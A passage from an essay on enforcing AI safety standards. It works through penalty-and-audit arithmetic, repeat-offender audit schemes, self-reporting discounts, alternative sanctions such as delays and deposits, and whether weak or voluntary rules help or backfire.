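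Companies that fear penalties should be more careful about legally binding promises, for example by promising less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply with SB 53, rather than submitting its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The thinner document defined levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards. OpenAI also has one framework for its own decisions and another to explain how it meets regulatory requirements. Even a fine of $1 million seems to affect what a company is willing to put in a legally binding document. This need not be cynical, because a company that fully intended to keep its detailed policy might still fear being penalized by mistake.

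The restraint of late 2026 is harder to interpret because all three motives were present. The companies had just experienced alarming incidents, which could have frightened people who care about safety. Federal and state authorities were investigating, and voluntary action might have prevented a law. OpenAI's cancelled model was also a flawed product. A pause that continued after the investigations ended and a rival moved ahead would be much better evidence of concern for safety.

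Embedded evaluators allow a closer comparison, because Anthropic and OpenAI made much the same promise in the same month under similar political pressure. Both publicly announced respected evaluators, but Anthropic gave METR much broader access and more freedom to publish than OpenAI allowed, which is harder for a company to do. Anthropic may care more about outside scrutiny, but it may also have had less to lose. OpenAI was facing a state investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and anything an evaluator published about OpenAI's practices could have become evidence against the company.

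METR's reports from inside Anthropic could provide the missing evidence, since its staff can examine internal practices and publish what they find. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, warned in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. But they could test a promise without reading everything, by choosing at random a few burdensome safeguards that outsiders can't see and checking whether the company had applied them before anyone asked.

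## How a regulator could set the penalty and the audit rate

A regulator can use the compliance condition in reverse. It decides which breaches it wants to deter, then looks for the cheapest combination of penalty and audits that makes them unprofitable. The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate G, the gain from the breach that developers would most like to commit. Revenue before and after earlier releases gives a starting point, and the developer's own launch forecasts would give a better one if the regulator can demand them.
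2. Measure the detection rate that auditors can really reach, for instance by planting faults in sample records or sending a second team to repeat some audits.
3. Find the largest penalty that the law allows and the developer can pay, and estimate how often a finding would lead to it.
4. Choose the audits that satisfy q × F ≥ G at the lowest cost, with a margin for errors in the first three steps.
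5. Work out what false sanctions would cost an honest developer and, if the standard is voluntary, whether that developer would still join.

Sometimes step 4 has no solution. When a breach is worth $25 million and the fine can't exceed $3 million, as in the earlier New York example, extra audits can't make compliance more profitable than a breach. The regulator then needs a heavier sanction or a way to reduce G.

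### A worked example

Suppose a regulator expects a breach to be worth $25 million to a developer. It can fine the developer up to $500 million, and it imposes the full fine in 80% of cases where an audit finds a breach. The regulator can buy three kinds of audit. Their prices loosely follow the ranges that Brundage and colleagues gave for their assurance levels. The detection rates are assumptions, and they apply to a breach that the developer tries to hide.

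| Audit of one release | Price | Detection rate | Cost per breach found if every developer cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | $450,000 | 5% | $9 million |
| Moderate | $1 million | 50% | $2 million |
| Deep | $3 million | 90% | $3.3 million |

The moderate audit is the best value and the cheapest audit is the worst. A developer that expects a moderate audit faces an average penalty of $200 million (0.5 × 0.8 × $500 million). If the regulator audits one release in eight, the expected penalty is $25 million and the average audit cost is $125,000 per release.

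That is enough only if the true gain is $25 million. Suppose the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and the regulator sees a one-in-ten chance that the true gain is above $100 million. The table assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the true gain is as likely to be at least double the estimate as it is to be at most half.

| Chance that the penalty is large enough | Gain covered | Audit rate needed | Average cost per release |
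|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $25 million | 12.5%, moderate | $125,000 |
| 75% | $52 million | 26%, moderate | $260,000 |
| 90% | $100 million | 50%, moderate | $500,000 |
| 95% | $148 million | 74%, moderate | $740,000 |
| 99% | $310 million | 86%, deep | $2.6 million |

To be 90% sure of deterring the breach, the regulator has to plan for a G four times its best estimate. To be 99% sure, it has to use deep audits, because moderate audits would not be enough even if they covered every release.

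The compliance rate a regulator should aim for depends on how much harm a breach does. Raising compliance from 50% to 90% costs $375,000 more per release and prevents a breach in 40% of cases, so it is worthwhile if the expected harm per breach exceeds about $0.9 million. Going from 90% to 95% is worthwhile above about $5 million, and going from 95% to 99% above about $46 million. If skipping a test adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs outsiders $1 billion, the expected harm is $10 million and the regulator should stop at 95%. If it adds a 5% chance, the expected harm is $50 million and the regulator should pay for the deep audits needed to reach 99%.

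The regulator may also be wrong about q, the probability of a sanction. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the true probability is less than half its estimate, the margin needed for 90% confidence rises from 4 times to about 4.7 times, rather than doubling to 8, because both estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong at once.

Suppose that 5% of audits of honest developers report a breach by mistake, and the regulator punishes these findings as often as true ones. The audit rate needed for 90% confidence rises from 50% to 56%, and an honest developer loses an average of $11 million per release to false sanctions. The developer will not join a voluntary standard if its benefit, after compliance costs, is less than that loss. A second team could check each finding before the regulator imposes a fine. Checking a specific allegation is easier than discovering a breach, so this should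 remove more false findings than true ones.

### The argument for high fines and rare audits

The example uses the largest fine available because, in Becker's model, a fine moves money from the offender to the state, whereas an audit uses up skilled people's time. If developers respond only to the expected penalty, the regulator can double the fine and halve the audit rate without losing any deterrence. It can repeat this until the fine is very large and audits are rare.

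A higher fine would save very little on audits of frontier AI. Ignoring false findings, raising the fine from $500 million to $5 billion would cut the audit rate needed for 90% confidence from 50% to 5%, saving $450,000 per release. If six developers each released four models a year, the total saving would be about $11 million a year. The higher fine would also create several problems for the regulator.

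Companies can arrange to have less to lose from a penalty. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on enforcement, cites evidence that large US corporations put environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets. An AI company could do the same with a risky model unless the law made the parent company liable.

Developers also fight large fines harder. Heyes quotes William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, as saying that companies contested four out of five of his decisions in court. In the worked example, a developer caught by an auditor has an 80% chance of paying the fine. Any developer facing a fine above $50 million would gain by paying $20 million for lawyers who could halve that chance. If every developer hired them, the regulator would have to audit every release, instead of half, to keep the expected penalty at $100 million. Heyes describes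 a model by Nowell and Shogren in which a higher fine for illegal dumping can lead to more dumping, because firms put more effort into contesting the fine.

A company can also spend money to make itself harder to inspect. A factory might add clean, idle areas for inspectors to waste time on, and an AI company might keep sensitive decisions out of its written records. In his own model, Heyes found that frequent inspections and heavy penalties encourage concealment, while thorough inspections discourage it. A regulator that expects concealment should therefore lean towards thorough audits of fewer releases. The moderate audit was better value in the example only because the detection rates were fixed.

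Rarer audits with larger fines also make mistaken penalties harder to bear. With a tenth of the audits and ten times the fine, an honest developer still loses an average of $11 million per release, but now faces a 1-in-450 chance of losing $5 billion. That could keep a risk-averse developer out of a voluntary standard. In *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020) show that a higher expected sanction doesn't necessarily increase compliance when people can opt out and enforcers make errors.

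No fine can match the harm from the worst accidents. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs $10 trillion is an expected harm of $10 billion. With q at 0.05, the fine under the earlier harm-based rule would be $200 billion, or about half of Alphabet's revenue for 2025. A regulator that only wants to prevent the breach can base the fine on the developer's gain instead, and use the size of the harm mainly to decide how wide a margin to leave.

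### Auditing past violators more often

US environmental enforcement records suggest that firms sometimes comply when the simple condition predicts they won't. According to Heyes, Connecticut found about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221 each. That is less than $6 per known violation, yet US firms seemed to comply most of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who offered an explanation in a 1988 article.

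In his two-group scheme, mentioned earlier, a firm that fails an audit moves to the strict group, and one that passes an audit there may return. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme with these numbers:

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 20% | 50% |
| Fine | 50 | 300 |
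| Expected fine for a violation | 10 | 150 |
| Cost of complying | 200 | 200 |
| Firm's best choice | Violate | Comply |

In the strict group, complying costs 50 more per period than the expected fine. But a firm that complies has a 45% chance of returning to the lenient group, because half of firms face an audit and 90% of those that pass can leave. With a discount factor of 0.9, the study's formulas imply that being in the lenient group is worth about 277 more than being in the strict one. The chance of returning is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or about 112, more than the extra 50 that complying costs.

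Firms in this example spend 31% of their time in the strict group, where they comply, and the regulator audits 29% of firms in an average period. If the regulator instead audited half of all firms every period and imposed a fine of 300 on every violator it caught, no firm would comply.

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the firms. The students violated the rule 89% of the time in the lenient group and 37% in the strict group, where the theory predicts 100% and zero. When a firm that passed an audit had only a 10% chance of leaving the strict group, the violation rate there rose to 49%, compared with a predicted 100%. So the students responded to the prospect of lenient treatment, but less sharply than the theory predicts.

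The scheme has a drawback for AI safety, since firms with good records break the rule all the time. A regulator could reduce this by making membership of the strict group expensive even for developers that comply. Suppose a developer that fails an audit has to wait a week for outside approval before each of its next eight releases. At $25 million a week, the delays would cost $200 million. With q at 0.2, a violator would lose an average of $40 million, which is enough to deter a $25 million breach without any fine.

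Developers also need a way out of the strict group. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if a regulator adds a group that nobody can leave, and auditors sometimes accuse honest firms, every firm eventually ends up in that third group.

#### Should regulators concentrate on repeat offenders?

Shimshack and Ward (2018) found a reason to keep threatening firms with good records. In their study of the US Clean Water Act, one additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. This was because regulators seldom had to carry out the threat against these firms, not because the firms were more sensitive to punishment. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) distinguishes fixed enforcement costs from those that rise with the number of offenders. A regulator that keeps most developers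 compliant saves on the second kind.

Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, suggest another explanation for the paradox, which is that the EPA tolerated some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. Suppose a firm faces two rules that each cost 15 to obey, and the maximum fine for breaking either is 10. If the regulator punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20 in fines. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm accepts and spends 15 on compliance. But the same offer would halve compliance at a firm that would otherwise have obeyed both rules. The bargain would also be dangerous if one rule protected against model theft and the other against a biological weapon.

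Some of the reported compliance may not have been real. Heyes cites a 1979 government report that estimated that only 3% of the sites officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. The Connecticut figures are therefore weak evidence that AI companies would obey a standard with tiny fines.

### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

A regulator can also learn about breaches by lowering the penalty for developers that report their own. In the worked example at 90% confidence, a developer that hides a breach faces an expected penalty of $100 million. If the penalty for reporting it is $99 million, a risk-neutral developer will report, deterrence hardly changes, and the regulator can save its investigators for developers that don't report. Heyes describes another benefit, from a model by Livernois and McKenna. A firm that reports a broken pollution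 control also has to repair it, so a regulator may get cleaner air by penalizing the failure to report more than the original violation. A failed safety monitor at an AI company is a similar case.

Too large a discount for self-reporting can make a breach profitable. If the penalty for a reported breach were $50 million, a developer could commit a breach worth $60 million, report it and keep $10 million. Without the discount, the expected penalty of $100 million would have deterred the breach. The reduced penalty should therefore be no lower than the expected penalty, q × F, which in this example means a discount of at most 80%.

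Where that expected penalty is already too low to deter a breach, any discount makes the breach more profitable. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, argue that discounts for self-reporting or for running a compliance programme can increase harm in this way. California's maximum fine is far below the gain in the earlier example, so discounting it would give the regulator information but weaken deterrence further. A regulator in that position would do better to reserve the discount for accidental breaches, though a developer might then describe a deliberate breach as an accident.

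### Randomised audits and checks on harm

With a precise rule, developers know exactly how far they can go. If a model needs extra safeguards once it scores 20% on a test of dangerous abilities, a developer has a reason to aim for 19%. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error and copied profitable rivals. The table shows the average harm to consumers, on the simulation's own scale, and the share of firms whose real conduct was just inside the legal limit.

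| Type of rule | Harm | Firms just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.175 | 37% |
| Precise and fixed | 0.202 | 41% |
| Precise, revised in response to events | 0.194 | 41% |
| The same, with randomised audits and a check on harm | 0.177 | 38% |

The last design used no more audits than the regulator's existing budget allowed. It randomly varied how auditors treated firms near the limit, and it let the regulator intervene when a firm seemed to be causing harm, even if the firm had followed the rules.

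The check on harm accounted for most of the reduction in harm. In a smaller set of runs, harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197 without the check, but only to 0.179 without the randomisation. With neither, but with the audit rate increased from 12% to 16%, harm was 0.196. The firms were simulated, and He chose their costs and harms instead of measuring them in a real industry.

For AI, the closest thing to a check on harm would be a review after an incident or near miss. This would work best for frequent, visible failures, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, and badly for a skipped biological-weapons test, which may cause no visible harm until it is too late. Random selection is more useful for such tests, if only because a developer that can't predict which records an auditor will request has to keep all of them in order.

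### Delays, market access, licences and deposits

Other sanctions can avoid some of the problems with fines. The table uses the same developer as before, which has revenue of $52 billion a year, loses $25 million for each week a new model is late, and keeps half of its other revenue as profit. The table also assumes that a fifth of the developer's business is in the EU.

| Sanction | Cost to the developer | Main difficulty |
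|---|---|---|
| Fine | Up to the legal maximum | Caps, appeals, limited assets |
| Forced delay of five weeks | $125 million | Must begin before the developer has won the market |
| Loss of the EU market | About $100 million a week | Hurts customers, so regulators hesitate |
| Outside approval for the next eight releases, one week each | $200 million | Needs enough qualified evaluators |
| Forfeited deposit of $500 million | $500 million | Ties up money that a small developer may not have |

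Forced delay is especially useful when G is uncertain. If a week's delay costs the developer as much as a week's lead is worth, the regulator only has to establish how much time the developer saved, not what that time was worth in dollars. With q at 0.2, it would have to impose five weeks of delay for each week saved. That threat is more believable than the one required at a q of 0.05, which was 40 months of delay for a two-month lead. The method fails if being first is worth much more than a few weeks of sales, because a later delay can't take the lead back.

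Losing market access can cost a developer far more than a fine, but withdrawing a popular model also harms the hospitals and businesses that depend on it. Developers know this, so they may not believe the threat. Licence conditions are easier to impose because customers can keep using existing models. They also raise the chance of detecting the next breach.

A deposit makes sure the money is there to pay the penalty. If the regulator can keep it as soon as it finds a breach, and the developer has to appeal to get it back, a long court case no longer works in the developer's favour. The cost is moderate for a large company. If the regulator pays 4% interest and the developer's capital costs 10%, a $500 million deposit costs $30 million a year. A start-up might need an insurer to guarantee the sum, which would give the insurer its own reason to check how the start-up behaves.

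### How a weak standard can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case where a weak rule that everyone obeys makes the product less safe than no rule. This differs from the analysis so far, in which a stricter rule means more safety as long as developers obey it.

Their model has two stages. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist, such as a hospital software company, then adapts the AI model and can make it safer. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the two firms split the revenue equally.

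| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety. When the law requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will make up the difference to stay in business. The developer's profit rises, the specialist's profit nearly disappears, and the product is slightly less safe.

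The loss can be larger. With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the legal minimum, so a requirement of 0.38 would reduce safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over the split in advance. In their example with a requirement of 0.49, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and adds 0.245 to safety, the specialist makes no profit, and final safety is still 0.49. They prove that, in this version of the model, some weak requirement on the specialist alone will backfire whenever the two firms share revenue.

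Requirements on both firms have the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn a third more. They couldn't reach this result by themselves, because each firm's effort also earns money for the other. Once the developer had done its share, the specialist would profit from doing less than it had promised. A binding rule prevents this, so both firms have a reason to ask for one.

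The model assumes that customers pay for safety and that a specialist can add whatever protections the developer leaves out. The second assumption is often false. A hospital supplier can filter a chatbot's answers, but it can't stop someone from stealing the developer's weights. The danger is greatest for laws that regulate particular uses of AI but impose no requirements on the developer.

Weak rules could also affect later politics, either by making stronger rules seem normal or by convincing legislators that the problem is solved. The June 2026 essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* concludes that the evidence doesn't clearly favour either view.

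### Mandatory or voluntary

The best argument for mandatory rules is that a developer can't opt out if it wants to keep selling in the jurisdiction. This removes the upper limit on workable penalties, which existed because developers could stay out of a voluntary standard. Auditors also get a legal right to enter, and a company can't rewrite the rule when a rival launches a better model. A careful developer no longer has to worry that its competitors never signed up.

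A law can go further and require approval before release, which no voluntary standard can impose on a developer that is determined to launch. The developer then can't collect the gain from launching early until it has shown that it ran the tests. This reduces G directly, so it works even if fines are small and courts are slow.

Supporters of voluntary standards can reply that a law needs something definite to enforce, which the science of AI safety often can't provide. Anthropic's own staff couldn't tell whether some of the company's models had crossed its thresholds. If a legislature had written those thresholds into law, developers might now be training models to score just below them, as the simulated firms learned to do. A legislature may also take years to replace a bad test that a company can replace in a week.

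The threat of a fine can also make companies less open, because it gives developers reason to call their lawyers and write less down. By contrast, Anthropic has given METR wider access than any US law requires. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* sets out when a cooperative approach can do better than strict deterrence. The regulator has to be willing to forgive, suitable sanctions must be available, and firms must care enough about future dealings with the regulator to give up a short-term gain.

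The case for voluntary standards is weakest on that last condition, because developers that expect the race to end soon discount the future heavily. The case is much stronger on what a standard should contain. Researchers still disagree about whether the tests developers have announced measure the danger, and a law that settled the question now would probably get it wrong. A law could instead require developers to run the tests they have announced, keep the records and let auditors see them, since an auditor can establish from records whether a developer ran a test before release.
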